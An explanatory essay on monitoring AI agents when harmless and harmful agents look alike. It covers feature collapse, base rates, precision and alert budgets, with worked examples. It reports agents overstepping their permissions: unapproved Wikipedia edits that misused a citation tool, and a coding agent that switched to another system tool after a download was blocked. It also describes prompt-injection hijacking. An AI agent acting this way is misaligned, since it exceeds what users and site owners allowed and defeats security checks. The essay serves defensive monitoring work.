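# Monitoring AI agents when benign and malicious agents look alike

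## Why automation and speed no longer mark out attackers

In computer security, a monitor is a system that watches activity and raises alerts, which a person reviews or which trigger an automatic action such as a block. Shops, banks, employers and AI companies run monitors. On the web, monitors have long treated automation and high speed as signs of an attack, because ordinary users were people who clicked and typed at a human pace. Some of those people now use AI agents to browse, buy and write code for them, and these agents are also fast and automated.

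An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as browsing, running commands or buying. *FP-Agent* (2026), a paper on recognising agents that browse the web, describes how these agents are usually built from a language model, a set of tools it can call, and a system prompt of standing instructions. The software gives the model the current state of the browser, and the model outputs a tool call, such as a click or text for a form. The software executes the call, and the loop repeats with the changed page. A harmful agent is one whose actions do damage or exceed its permissions.

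### What an alert is

A visitor to an online shop's login page tries 300 usernames in a minute, at even intervals, each with a single password. The shop's monitor raises an alert, and an employee recognises that the visitor is testing stolen passwords and blocks them. The monitor flagged the session, which is one connected run of activity by one agent or person, based on its surface features. Surface features are traits of how somebody carries out an activity, such as speed, regular timing and scripted commands, as opposed to what the activity does.

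A few measures describe how well a monitor does this, and people easily mix them up:

- Base rate: the share of all sessions that are harmful, before anyone considers any evidence.
- Recall: the share of harmful sessions that the monitor flags.
- False-positive rate: the share of harmless sessions that the monitor flags.
- Precision: the share of flagged sessions that are in fact harmful.
- Likelihood ratio: how many times more common a feature is among harmful sessions than among harmless ones. At 1 the feature carries no information.
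- Alert budget: the number of false alarms a day that reviewers can afford to read.

A monitor that flagged every session would have 100 per cent recall but would be worthless, because its false-positive rate would also be 100 per cent and its precision would equal the base rate of malicious sessions.

### Three places to watch from

A website operator sees an agent from outside. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, collect evidence at three layers. The network layer shows the visitor's IP address and how its software opens an encrypted connection. The second layer is the HTTP headers, short lines of text sent with each request, including the user-agent string, in which the software names itself. At the browser layer, a script on the page reads details such as screen resolution, fonts and plugins. This layer can be missing, because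 a visitor that sends requests directly to an API may never run the script.

The operator also knows which pages the visitor opened and what it entered there, but not what the user asked for or what the agent did on the site before. Even whether the agent or the person is acting can be unclear, because many agents hand control back to the user for a password or a payment. Rijo (2026) points out in *Checkout appears in 25% of AI agent sessions vs 15% for humans* that Clarity, Microsoft's free web analytics tool, cannot separate the two parts of such a session.

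A company can monitor activity from inside its own computers and network. Security software on a laptop can record which program started which, with what command, and which files and addresses it touched. These records show what happened much more directly than anything a website receives, but coding agents can be hard to judge from them. Elastic, a security software company, describes how the parent program carries a known vendor's signature and runs all day, while the shells and helpers it starts can look like a serious intrusion. The records include the command but not the reason for it, and they may not show that AI was involved. Sophos (2026), another security company, considers AI use in an attack hard to prove, and calls one of its cases unusual because the attacker's development framework was still on a device that its analysts could examine.

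The company whose model the agent runs on can see the conversation itself: the user's request, the pages and files that the software passed to the model, and each action the model chose. It can also compare many accounts. Anthropic uncovered the espionage campaign of September 2025 from this position. But the company sees the target system only through what the agent sends back, and it usually cannot tell whether a user who claims to own a server really owns it. It sees nothing if an attacker downloads a model with published weights and runs it on private hardware. Usually, nobody holds all three sets of records for the same session.

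### Why the old signal worked

Search engines have always used harmless robots called crawlers, which fetch web pages in order to index them. Fayolle and colleagues recount that site operators kept a fairly stable list of well-known crawlers to let in, such as Googlebot, and broadly blocked anything else that behaved unexpectedly. Apart from these crawlers, nearly all harmless visitors were people, while attackers needed automation for tasks such as testing a hundred thousand stolen passwords. A detector that measured only whether a visitor was a person could therefore also be used to detect attacks.

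The likelihood ratio makes the dependence plain:

likelihood ratio = (share of harmful sessions with the feature) ÷ (share of harmless sessions with the feature)

Automation used to mark out attackers because a large share of harmful sessions were automated and very few harmless ones were. As more harmless users send agents, the ratio of the first share to the second falls, even if attackers change nothing. The harmful share can't exceed 1, so the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the harmless share. Once one harmless session in ten is automated, automation can be at most ten times as common among harmful sessions as among harmless ones, however good the detector is.

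Feature collapse occurs when a feature's likelihood ratio falls towards 1 because harmless agents have come to share the feature. (Machine-learning researchers use similar words for an unrelated fault inside neural networks.) Feature collapse is one form of drift, which is any change in the monitored activity that makes a monitor's past accuracy a poor guide to its present accuracy.

It is still possible to tell agents from people. Fayolle and colleagues prompted six web agents to visit their test sites and could distinguish every one from human visitors. But even if a detector of automation is as accurate as ever, the site's owner may still not know which visitors to block, because benign agents are automated too.

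The old list of trusted names also doesn't work well for agents. In *The age of agents*, written for the network company Cloudflare, Lee explains that a crawler does one repetitive job for the firm that owns it, whereas an agent does whatever its user asks, such as planning a trip or ordering food. Knowing who made a crawler was therefore almost enough to know its purpose, but an agent's maker may have millions of users with as many purposes.

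### Three kinds of harmful agent, one record

An agent can be harmful in three ways. An attacker may run it, or may hijack someone else's agent, typically by prompt injection (planting instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read). *FP-Agent* notes that malicious websites can use prompt injection to extract a user's sensitive information. An agent may also do more than its user or the site's owner allowed, without any attacker involved.

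A likely case of overstepping came to light in October 2026. According to Greig (2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*), the foundation behind Wikipedia found that OpenAI agents had made edits without the disclosure and approval its rules require of bots. Some of the edits were attempts to misuse a citation tool to fetch data from other services. Agents also tried and failed to use the foundation's public note-taking tool this way. The edits look the same whether the agents overstepped without being told to or carried out an attack on someone's instructions.

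Benign and malicious agents can look alike even when they read stored browser passwords. Browsers encrypt saved passwords, and Windows has a built-in function that can decrypt such data for programs running under the user's account. Security software that watches for this might log that a script running under a developer's account called the function on the browser's data at 14:05.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to test a website that requires a login, and the agent decrypts login data saved in the browser to reuse the developer's own login. This is harmless if the developer agreed to it, and Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* documents harmless coding agents behaving this way. But an intruder who runs an agent on the same laptop to collect passwords can leave the same line in the log. So can the developer's own agent after it reads a web page with hidden instructions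 to gather credentials, or an agent that nobody has attacked but that takes a password from the browser because it was asked to fix a failing test and wasn't given one.

The Hacker News concludes that for harmless, attacker-run and hijacked agents, an action alone is weaker evidence than it used to be. Telling these cases apart requires knowing who gave the instruction, what the user had allowed and where any passwords went afterwards, none of which appears in the log entry for the action.

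### Adoption and imitation

Harmful and harmless sessions can come to look alike because harmless users adopt automation or because attackers imitate harmless users. These two changes weaken a monitor in different ways.

Muse, a personal agent from Meta, runs on a virtual computer in a data centre. In *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that 99.3 per cent of requests in a sample of Muse's traffic came from cloud and content-delivery infrastructure. A rule that treats home connections as safe and data centres as suspicious will now wrongly flag ordinary customers who shop through Muse.

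Imitation often starts with the user-agent string, which any program can set to any value. DataDome (2026), a company that sells bot protection, visited roughly 700,000 sites under a false ChatGPT-style name, and 79.7 per cent neither blocked nor challenged the visitor. That figure probably overstates how well the disguise works, because many sites would have let in a visitor under any name. Rijo's *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites* (2026) describes another DataDome test, in which 65.3 per cent of 21,491 popular sites stopped none of ten test bots. Attackers do use false names, however. SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Agent Traffic Surging While Most Organizations Lack Visibility* (2026) reports, from DataDome's data, millions of fraudulent requests under the names of Meta's and OpenAI's agents.

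As legitimate users adopt agents, the monitor's false-positive rate rises, and its operator notices because the alert queue gets longer. When attackers imitate legitimate users, recall falls, but missed attacks produce no alerts. Adoption continues regardless of what the monitor does, while attackers who imitate will adjust when the monitor changes. Adoption also makes imitation easier, because once a shop has to admit agents, an attacker's software only needs to pass for an agent rather than a person.

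### How much agent traffic there is

Published estimates of agents' share of traffic differ by a factor of several hundred, mostly because they cover different kinds of traffic. In mid-2026, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear wrote in Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* that agent traffic had crossed a threshold, with more than half of internet traffic now non-human, but that figure includes every crawler and scraper. DataDome's narrower "AI agents" category still includes crawlers that collect training data. The newer counts in Packer's *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* (2026) and Microsoft Clarity's *What AI Agents Did on Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026* (2026) cover only agents that visit sites on a user's behalf.

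| Who counted | What the firm offers | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare Radar, in Rijo | Hosting and security, including bot blocking | All bots | 57.4% of web-page traffic, week ending 5 June 2026 |
| DataDome, in Rijo | Bot protection | AI agents and AI crawlers | 1.25% of requests, July 2025 to June 2026 |
| Packer | Bot and agent detection | AI assistants using a real browser | 0.2% of 9.8 million visitors, 30 days to late November 2026 |
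| Microsoft Clarity | Free analytics; Microsoft also makes an agent, Copilot | Sessions involving known companies' agents | 0.09% of sessions on 979 shopping sites, 30 November 2026 |

There does not seem to be an independent count of agents' share of traffic. The closest comes from the Wikimedia Foundation, which sells no bot protection. InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026) reports that the foundation traced millions of automated requests to agents it links to OpenAI, but this measures load rather than share. Among the commercial counts, Packer's deserves some trust because it goes against the seller's interest, although it comes from a two-month-old service with a few dozen customers. Clarity chose the shopping sites with the most agent traffic and still found only about one agent session for every 1,100 human ones.

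AI agent traffic is growing fast on every count. DataDome's *The AI Traffic Report Q2 2026* (2026) put AI agent requests at 17.7 billion for the second quarter, up 45 per cent on the first. Requests rose a further 41.5 per cent in the third quarter, to nearly 25 billion, half of them from two Meta crawlers. Pogorelec reports that requests from agentic browsers, which matter most here, rose from 12.5 million in August to 58.2 million in September, still under 1 per cent of an average month's AI requests in that quarter. Clarity recorded an 88 per cent rise in agent sessions over three weeks but, as Rijo objects, did not give the starting volume.

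AI agents visit the same login and checkout pages that attackers with stolen passwords or cards target. *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports, from DataDome's data, that AI traffic to login pages rose more than eightfold in the first half of 2026. Clarity recorded a checkout step in 25 per cent of agent sessions and 15 per cent of human ones, but noted that the person may have done the clicking in the agent sessions.

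Feature collapse has therefore hardly begun on the average website. By Packer's count, about one in 300 visitors, excluding bots, is an agent. Even if all those agents were harmless, automation could still be up to about 300 times as common among harmful sessions as among harmless ones, ignoring older kinds of harmless bot. The maximum ratio may be far lower at a login page popular with agents, or on a developer's laptop.

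Whether a given ratio makes for useful alerts depends on how rare harmful sessions are, so a sensible first step in building or judging a monitor is to calculate how the value of an alert changes with the mix of agents. The next step is to test which features still separate harmful agents from harmless ones. Where surface features fail, the monitor needs evidence about who an agent acts for and what it is allowed to do, and then about its actions and their results. All of this needs measuring before anyone relies on it, using test cases that include benign look-alikes, which are harmless activities that resemble an attack, such as the developer's login test. Doubtful cases then need a process for review and response, and the monitor needs upkeep as its traffic changes.

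## Working out what an alert is worth when the mix of agents changes

An alert's value depends mainly on the monitor's precision. Test results alone aren't enough to determine that precision, because it also depends on how rare harmful sessions are on the service where the monitor runs.

A hypothetical online service has 1,000,000 sessions a day, of which 990,000 are human and 10,000 are automated. Of the automated sessions, 2,000 are harmful and 8,000 are harmless. None of the human sessions are harmful. The service's monitor has a single rule, which is to flag every automated session, and it always tells people and programs apart correctly.

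### From base rate to precision

The rule flags 10,000 sessions a day and 2,000 of them are harmful, so its precision is 20 per cent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer from rates instead of counts. On a service with N sessions a day, a monitor flags N × base rate × recall harmful sessions and N × (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate harmless ones. Precision is the number of harmful flagged sessions divided by the number of all flagged sessions, and N cancels out:

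precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

Here the base rate is 0.2 per cent, recall is 100 per cent and the false-positive rate is 8,000 ÷ 998,000, or about 0.8 per cent. Precision is therefore 0.002 ÷ (0.002 + 0.008), or 20 per cent again.

The same rule is simpler in odds, meaning the number of harmful sessions for each harmless one:

odds after the alert = odds before the alert × likelihood ratio

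The likelihood ratio of an alert is the monitor's recall divided by its false-positive rate. For automation, this is 100 per cent divided by 0.8 per cent, or about 125. Before any evidence, the odds that a session is harmful are 2,000 to 998,000, or 1 to 499. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio gives about 1 to 4, so about one alert in five is correct.

Four in five alerts are false because harmless sessions outnumber harmful ones 499 to 1, even though a likelihood ratio of 125 is strong evidence by most standards. Judging an alert only by the test's accuracy, without accounting for this imbalance, is the base-rate fallacy.

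### Axelsson's argument

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to computer security. Axelsson described a hypothetical office with a few tens of workstations, which together produce about a million audit records (log entries of what users and programs did) a day. He assumed one or two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten records. With two intrusions, 20 of the day's million records are evidence of an attack, a base rate of 1 in 50,000.

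Even if the detector catches every intrusion, its false-positive rate has to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With a recall of 70 per cent, which Axelsson thought more realistic, precision at the same false-positive rate is still 58 per cent. Precision depends much less on recall than on the false-positive rate. Axelsson counted ten records as one event, so the office has 100,000 events a day, and a rate of 1 in 100,000 means one false alarm a day. At 1 in 1,000, there would be 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, a precision of about 2 per cent.

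Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits an intrusion detector more than the ability to recognise attacks does. A longer version from 2000, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, compared this requirement with published test results. Several detectors had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, though a few came close. Axelsson assumed the base rate, as he acknowledged in both papers, and the requirement depends on it. If intrusions were ten times as common, the highest acceptable false-positive rate would be about ten times as high.

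People who build monitors still commit the base-rate fallacy. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a classifier that detects the malicious commands attackers type when they use a computer's built-in tools. In use, it raised far more false alarms than its makers expected, and they later traced the excess to the base rate.

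A monitor's precision can look much higher on test data than it would be in real traffic, because test data often contains a far higher proportion of attacks. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, mentions a test set in which 40 per cent of the cases were attacks. A monitor with 80 per cent recall and a 5 per cent false-positive rate in both settings would have a precision of 91 per cent on that test set and 3 per cent on the example service.

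Monitors built for AI agents have the same weakness. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran mainstream safety monitors on benchmark records of agents at work and found that between 39.4 and 57.9 per cent of the alarms were false. The share of false alarms would be higher on a live service where unsafe behaviour is rarer than in the benchmarks.

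### When harmless users switch to agents

Now suppose the users behind 200,000 of the harmless human sessions start sending AI agents instead. The agents do the same harmless things, and the attackers change nothing. The middle column of the table shows the result. The last column shows what happens if the number of harmful sessions then doubles while everything else stays the same.

| | Before adoption | After adoption | After adoption, with twice the attacks |
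|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions, all automated | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Harmless automated sessions | 8,000 | 208,000 | 208,000 |
| Harmless human sessions | 990,000 | 790,000 | 790,000 |
| Base rate | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Likelihood ratio of automation | 125 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Alerts a day | 10,000 | 210,000 | 212,000 |
| Precision | 20% | 0.95% | 1.9% |

Adoption leaves the base rate at 0.2 per cent, because neither the number of harmful sessions nor the total number of sessions changes. But 20.8 per cent of harmless sessions are now automated, so automation is only 4.8 times as common among harmful sessions as among harmless ones. This feature collapse reduces precision from one alert in five to about one in 105. Recall stays at 100 per cent, so a team that tracks only the share of attacks it catches would not notice the problem.

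Doubling the attacks shifts the base rate. The likelihood ratio stays at 4.8 because automation is as informative about a session as before, and precision roughly doubles because there are more attacks to find.

Precision alone doesn't show whether attacks have fallen or feature collapse has occurred. Without adoption, a fall in attacks from 2,000 a day to 77 would also have reduced precision from 20 per cent to 0.95 per cent. But the number of alerts would have fallen to 8,077, whereas adoption raised it to 210,000. If attacks have fallen, the rule is as informative as before and the service may only need fewer reviewers, but after feature collapse the service needs other evidence.

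Axelsson described a version of this risk in a 1999 paper, warning designers against any rule that might fire on harmless activity, including activity that nobody knows about when the rule is written.

The middle column is a scenario, with a far larger share of agents than Packer counted on real websites. It needs a 26-fold rise, which could happen quickly at a service popular with agents. Fortune (2026) reports that the security firm HUMAN Security counted 7,851 per cent growth in a year in traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms. That is about an 80-fold rise, though from a very low start.

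### What a second rule has to achieve

After adoption, the monitor can keep automation as a first filter and apply a second rule only to the 210,000 automated sessions. If the second rule has a recall of 80 per cent, it flags 1,600 of the 2,000 harmful sessions. To reach a precision of 50 per cent, it can flag at most 1,600 of the 208,000 harmless automated sessions, a false-positive rate of 0.77 per cent. To stay within 100 false alarms a day, it needs a false-positive rate of 0.048 per cent, which would raise precision to 94 per cent.

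Before adoption, with only 8,000 harmless automated sessions, the same two targets would have allowed false-positive rates of 20 per cent and 1.25 per cent. Adoption made both requirements 26 times stricter. An unchanged rule that just met the limit of 100 false alarms a day before adoption would now raise 2,600.

The odds form gives a quick check. After the first filter the odds are 1 to 104, so a second rule needs a likelihood ratio of 104 to make them even. Dividing 80 per cent by 0.77 per cent gives about 104.

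The builder has to measure that ratio among automated sessions only. Suppose that 90 per cent of automated sessions have evenly timed clicks, whether they are harmful or not, and that no human session does. Among automated sessions, even timing then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it adds nothing to the first filter. Across all sessions its ratio is 4.8, but only because it indicates automation, which has the same ratio. Multiplying the two would give 23 and count the same evidence twice. Most of the old surface features overlap with automation to some degree, so multiplying their ratios causes the same error.

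Anthropic runs a two-step monitor of this kind on its coding agent, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a fast classifier checks each risky action and leans towards blocking it. A slower classifier, which reasons before it answers, then checks only the actions the fast one flagged. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the fast classifier alone had a false-positive rate of 8.5 per cent, and the two together had 0.4 per cent. Adding the slower classifier also raised the miss rate from 6.6 to 17 per cent on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

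If one action in 500 were harmful, the same rate as for sessions on the example service, the fast classifier alone would have a precision of about 2 per cent on these figures, and the two steps together about 29 per cent. The second step is clearly worth having, although 52 actions are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely.

Raising the threshold on a single score takes less work than building a second rule, but it works only if harmful cases tend to score higher than harmless ones. Yan and colleagues ranked 510 alarms by the monitors' own risk scores and found true and false alarms mixed throughout the ranking, so no cutoff could separate them cleanly.

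### How many alerts reviewers can read

The limit of 100 false alarms a day is an alert budget, which depends on how many analysts are available. Erbacher's calculations use a rate of 12 alerts an hour per analyst. At that rate, 100 false alarms take one analyst about a working day. The original rule's 10,000 daily alerts would need just over 100 analysts on eight-hour shifts, and the 210,000 after adoption would need nearly 2,200. So even before adoption, nobody could have reviewed every automated session by hand.

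Security researchers borrowed the idea of a daily limit on false alarms from speech technology. *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (McHugh, 2000), a critique of tests that Lincoln Laboratory ran for DARPA, the US defence research agency, traces the idea back at least to the 1970s and a company whose software listened for chosen words in speech. A military customer believed that the software's users could handle alarms up to a certain average rate and would be overloaded above it. McHugh objects that false alarms per day depend on the traffic as much as on the detector, since the same detector raises ten times as many when traffic grows tenfold. A builder therefore needs the false-positive rate to compare monitors and the daily count to plan the work.

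McHugh also suggests counting all alerts, because real ones take time too. On the example service, a second rule that met the limit of 100 false alarms would still produce 1,700 alerts a day, 1,600 of them real, and reading them would take about 18 people.

Reviewers also get worse as they see more harmless cases. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security and relied on studies of power stations and paper mills. Those studies suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm once half its warnings are false.

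Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides some direct evidence. It reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked permission for its commands, and the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous one. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. They may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic also published the study to justify replacing such requests with its classifier. But the decline over a session is what we would expect from Axelsson's argument.

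The command classifier paper draws the opposite lesson from its many false alarms, arguing that it is better for analysts to sift through too many alerts than to risk missing an attack. That is reasonable as long as the analysts can review every alert. Once they can't, extra false alarms take attention away from real attacks, and an attack that the monitor flagged but nobody reviewed is still missed. How readily the monitor should raise alerts therefore depends on how much harm false alarms and missed attacks each do.

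Sorting alerts by severity can make limited review time go further. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) describes fixed rules that sent 243 findings about agents' failures to people and left 10,210 to automated monitoring, which cut the analysts' load 43-fold. The value of that reduction depends on how good the severity rules are, since nobody routinely reads the 10,210. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of the field, still lists alert fatigue and how to set thresholds in a principled way among the open problems.

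### Requests, sessions, accounts and operators

All these figures count sessions. The base rate for the same day's traffic is different when counted by requests, accounts or operators (the people or organisations behind one or more accounts). For example, Packer found that bots made up 44 per cent of visitors whose browsers ran scripts, well below Cloudflare's figure for all page fetches.

Agents widen such gaps because they send so many requests. In PPC Land's example, a person researching a camera might open three or four pages, while an agent doing the same task can send thousands of requests. Suppose, more cautiously, that each human session on the example service takes four requests and each automated one takes 100. The share of requests that belong to harmful sessions then falls from 4 per cent before adoption to 0.8 per cent after, although the share of sessions that are harmful hasn't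 changed. Someone who measured the base rate by counting requests might conclude that attacks were becoming less common.

Checking data in very small units also multiplies false alarms. Erbacher considered a site that received 2.5 terabytes of data a day and a detector that wrongly flagged 0.37 per cent of packets, the small pieces into which networks split data. That works out to about 442,000 false alarms an hour, enough to occupy nearly 37,000 analysts at any one time. Erbacher notes that sessions are a less troublesome unit.

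A false-positive rate that is low for single actions can also add up over a whole session. Anthropic's rate is 0.4 per cent per action. If errors were independent, a harmless session with 100 checked actions would have a 33 per cent chance of at least one wrong block. At Gusto, a company that uses the system, about 10 per cent of sessions include a block, whether correct or not. This is tolerable for Anthropic because a blocked agent usually finds another way to do the task. A monitor that ended the session at the first alert would need a much lower false-positive rate.

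Reviewing larger units, such as accounts instead of sessions, lowers the base rate of harm but provides more evidence about each case. If the 2,000 harmful sessions came from 40 of the service's 500,000 accounts, the base rate would be 0.008 per cent per account, compared with 0.2 per cent per session. But a reviewer would have about 50 sessions as evidence on each harmful account, and would open 40 cases instead of 1,600.

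Counting by account, however, makes false alarms more likely for busy customers. With a false-positive rate of 0.048 per cent per session, a harmless account that runs 1,000 agent sessions a day has a 38 per cent chance of at least one false alarm each day. An account-level monitor therefore has to adjust for account activity, for example by using the share of sessions that raise alerts.

The operator is the natural unit to judge when an attacker spreads the work across many accounts. If someone tries 300 stolen passwords from 300 accounts, one each, no single session or account looks unusual. But linking accounts to one operator is uncertain, because unrelated customers of the same agent company may share network addresses. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* also judges users rather than single signals. It argues that acting on every signal is too costly when few users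 are hackers, while ignoring signals makes the detector useless, and it proposes waiting-time policies for deciding how to respond.

McHugh defines the right unit for measuring a detector as the body of information on which the system decides whether to raise an alarm. DARPA had set a target of 0.1 per cent for false alarms without specifying the denominator. On the example service, the second rule's limit of 0.77 per cent of harmless automated sessions is also 0.16 per cent of all harmless sessions, so a seller could truthfully quote either figure.

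A sensible unit for a monitor to classify is the smallest one that contains the whole harmful pattern, provided the service can act on it. A single request may be enough to recognise an attempt to download a password file, but recognising slow password guessing requires looking at activity across an account or operator. The base rate, recall and false-positive rate must all use the same unit, or Bayes' rule gives a meaningless answer.

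### Which mistakes are visible

Reviewers soon notice feature collapse because it sends them far more alerts. But if the monitor blocks sessions automatically, no review queue builds up, and the only signs may be that customers who use agents complain and buy less.

A rise in attacks is much harder to see after adoption. When harmful sessions double, alerts rise from 210,000 to 212,000, an increase of under 1 per cent that ordinary daily variation could hide. Before adoption, the same doubling would have raised alerts by 20 per cent. An operator who knows the monitor's recall and false-positive rate can still estimate the base rate from alert counts, but with so many false alarms the estimate is sensitive to small errors in those rates.

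When a monitor misses more attacks, it can look as if fewer are happening. Suppose the second rule raises 1,700 alerts a day, 1,600 of them real, and attackers then change their methods so that its recall halves to 40 per cent. Alerts fall to 900 a day, but precision falls only from 94 to 89 per cent. The reviewers see what looks like a drop in attacks and a monitor nearly as accurate as before, while the number of harmful sessions it misses rises from 400 to 1,200 a day.

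Asking how often an unflagged session is harmless does not help either. Axelsson showed that this figure is close to 100 per cent whatever the recall, because nearly all activity is harmless. On the example service it is 99.96 per cent with a recall of 80 per cent, 99.88 per cent with a recall of 40 per cent, and 99.8 per cent with no monitor.

An operator's reaction to a flood of alerts can also cause missed attacks. Raising a threshold or exempting every visitor that claims to be a known agent shortens the queue immediately, but any attacks that get through as a result raise no alerts.

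*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that people review flagged cases to estimate false alarms and a sample of unflagged cases to estimate misses. If they sample some groups more heavily than others, they have to weight the results to match the real mix of cases.

When harm is this rare, reviewers can hardly avoid sampling some groups more heavily than others. With a recall of 80 per cent, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged sessions from the example service would contain a missed attack less than half the time. A sample of the same size drawn only from unflagged automated sessions would contain about two. Reviewers would have to read about 26,000 of these sessions to find 50 missed attacks.

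## Testing which features still separate harmful agents from harmless ones

After adoption, a second rule on the example service needs a likelihood ratio of about 104 among automated sessions for half its alerts to be correct. The monitor's builder can find out which existing features come near that with an audit:

1. List every feature the monitor uses, including any that feed a score bought from a vendor.
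2. Measure how often each feature occurs among harmless people, harmless agents and known attacks.
3. Divide its share among attacks by its share among harmless agents alone.
4. Repeat the calculation while holding the monitor's other features fixed.
5. Drop the feature, restrict it to a context where it still works, or keep it.

The table shows an invented audit of five features on the example service. For simplicity, it treats all 208,000 harmless automated sessions as agents.

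| Feature of the session | Harmless people | Harmless agents | Known attacks | Likelihood ratio against all harmless sessions | Likelihood ratio against harmless agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | 0% | 100% | 100% | 4.8 | 1 |
| Comes from a data centre | 1% | 60% | 70% | 5.3 | 1.2 |
| Tries another route after an error | 1% | 30% | 45% | 6.4 | 1.5 |
| Three or more failed logins | 2% | 2% | 60% | 30 | 30 |
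| More than three usernames tried | 0.1% | 0.1% | 40% | 400 | 400 |

The first three features look mildly useful when harmful agents are compared with all harmless sessions, but only because people's sessions rarely have them. They are almost useless for telling harmful agents from harmless ones. The two login features work equally well in both comparisons because harmless agents have no more trouble logging in than people do.

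Among automated sessions, a rule that flags those with more than three usernames would catch 800 of the 2,000 attacks and raise 208 false alarms, a precision of 79 per cent. A rule that flags those with three failed logins would catch 1,200 attacks but raise 4,160 false alarms, a precision of only 22 per cent.

The builder would stop treating automation and data-centre addresses as evidence of harm, although both still help to tell agents from people. Trying another route after an error might be worth counting as evidence only on certain pages. If 40 per cent of attacks on the password-reset page involve this behaviour and only 0.5 per cent of harmless agents there show it, the behaviour is 80 times as common in attacks on that page. The builder should confirm this on new sessions, because checking a hundred pages will turn up a few high ratios by chance.

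### Features that overlap

Multiplying the ratios of the two login features would give 12,000, which is far too high. If every session with more than three usernames also has three failed logins, whether it is harmful or not, the failed logins add no information, and the ratio for having both features is still 400.

Failed logins help separate attacks from harmless sessions when there are few usernames. Of the 1,200 attacks with three usernames or fewer, 400 (33 per cent) have three failed logins, compared with 3,952 (1.9 per cent) of the 207,792 remaining harmless agent sessions. Three failed logins are about 17.5 times as common among these attacks, so the feature is worth keeping as supporting evidence.

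With dozens of features, the builder cannot test one by comparing sessions that match on all the others, because too few sessions would match. A common substitute is to train the monitor with and without the feature and compare its accuracy on unseen sessions. The builder should remove one feature at a time and retest after each removal, because two features that carry the same information can each look dispensable while the other is present, and dropping both would lose it.

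### Finding sessions to count

The audit depends on sorting sessions accurately into three groups, and harmless agents are the hardest group to assemble. Sessions from the service's own test agents, or from customers who confirm what their agents did, make a cleaner group than all automated traffic, even though 99 per cent of that traffic is harmless. If all of it were counted as harmless, the 800 attacks that tried many usernames would join the 208 harmless sessions that did so. The feature would appear in 0.48 per cent of the "harmless" group instead of 0.1 per cent, and its ratio would fall from 400 to 83. No feature could score above 105 on this measure, however well it separated attacks from harmless sessions.

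Known attacks have a different bias, because the old monitor found most of them. If it looked only for data-centre addresses, every attack it found came from a data centre, and that feature will seem much better than it is. Attacks discovered in other ways, such as through complaints about stolen cards, help to correct this.

The harmless group also needs to be large. If one harmless agent session in a sample of 1,000 has a feature, the true share could plausibly be as high as 0.56 per cent. If 40 per cent of attacks have the feature, the ratio in the sample is 400, but the true ratio could plausibly be as low as about 70, below the 104 that the second rule requires.

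### What coding agents set off on company computers

Sophos provides real-world data on harmless agents. Over seven days in June 2026, it counted the Windows machines on which AI coding agents triggered its behavioural rules, either directly or through programs they started. Some of these rules block an action, while others silently record it. Sophos grouped the hits by the tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

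| Tactic | Share of blocking hits | Share of silent hits |
|---|---|---|
| Credential access (getting at passwords and other login data) | 56.2% | Not among the largest |
| Execution (running code) | 28.8% | 11.1% |
| Evasion (avoiding security software) | Not among the largest | 38.5% |
| Command and control (traffic like that between an intruder and a hijacked machine) | Not among the largest | 34.0% |

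The rule against decrypting saved browser data accounted for 42.6 per cent of the credential hits, and the developer's login test would set it off. A mode that Sophos' software enters when it suspects an attack in progress accounted for 4.1 per cent of all blocking hits. In the cases Sophos examined, the agents were trying to run little-known programs, none of which appeared malicious.

In one case, OpenAI's coding agent Codex tried to download the Python installer from Python's official website. It used certutil, a Windows tool for managing certificates that attackers often use to fetch files, and Sophos' software blocked it. Codex tried again one second later and several more times ten minutes later. It then switched to bitsadmin, another built-in tool, which a different rule blocked. Sophos says that changing tools after a block used to distinguish a live intruder from a simple script,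 but that harmless agents now do it routinely.

The percentages in the table are shares of rule hits, not false-positive rates. Calculating a false-positive rate requires the number of harmless machines or sessions that the rules watched, including those that set off none. If 100 machines had blocking hits, the shares would be the same whether 200 or 200,000 machines had run coding agents. The shares also depend on how many rules Sophos has written for each tactic. Without a matching count of how often attackers set off each rule, it isn't possible to calculate a likelihood ratio.

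Sophos could not confirm that every hit was harmless. In one case, Cursor, another coding agent, tried to place a script in the folder of programs that Windows runs at startup. The script's name suggested an ordinary application, but Sophos did not have its contents.

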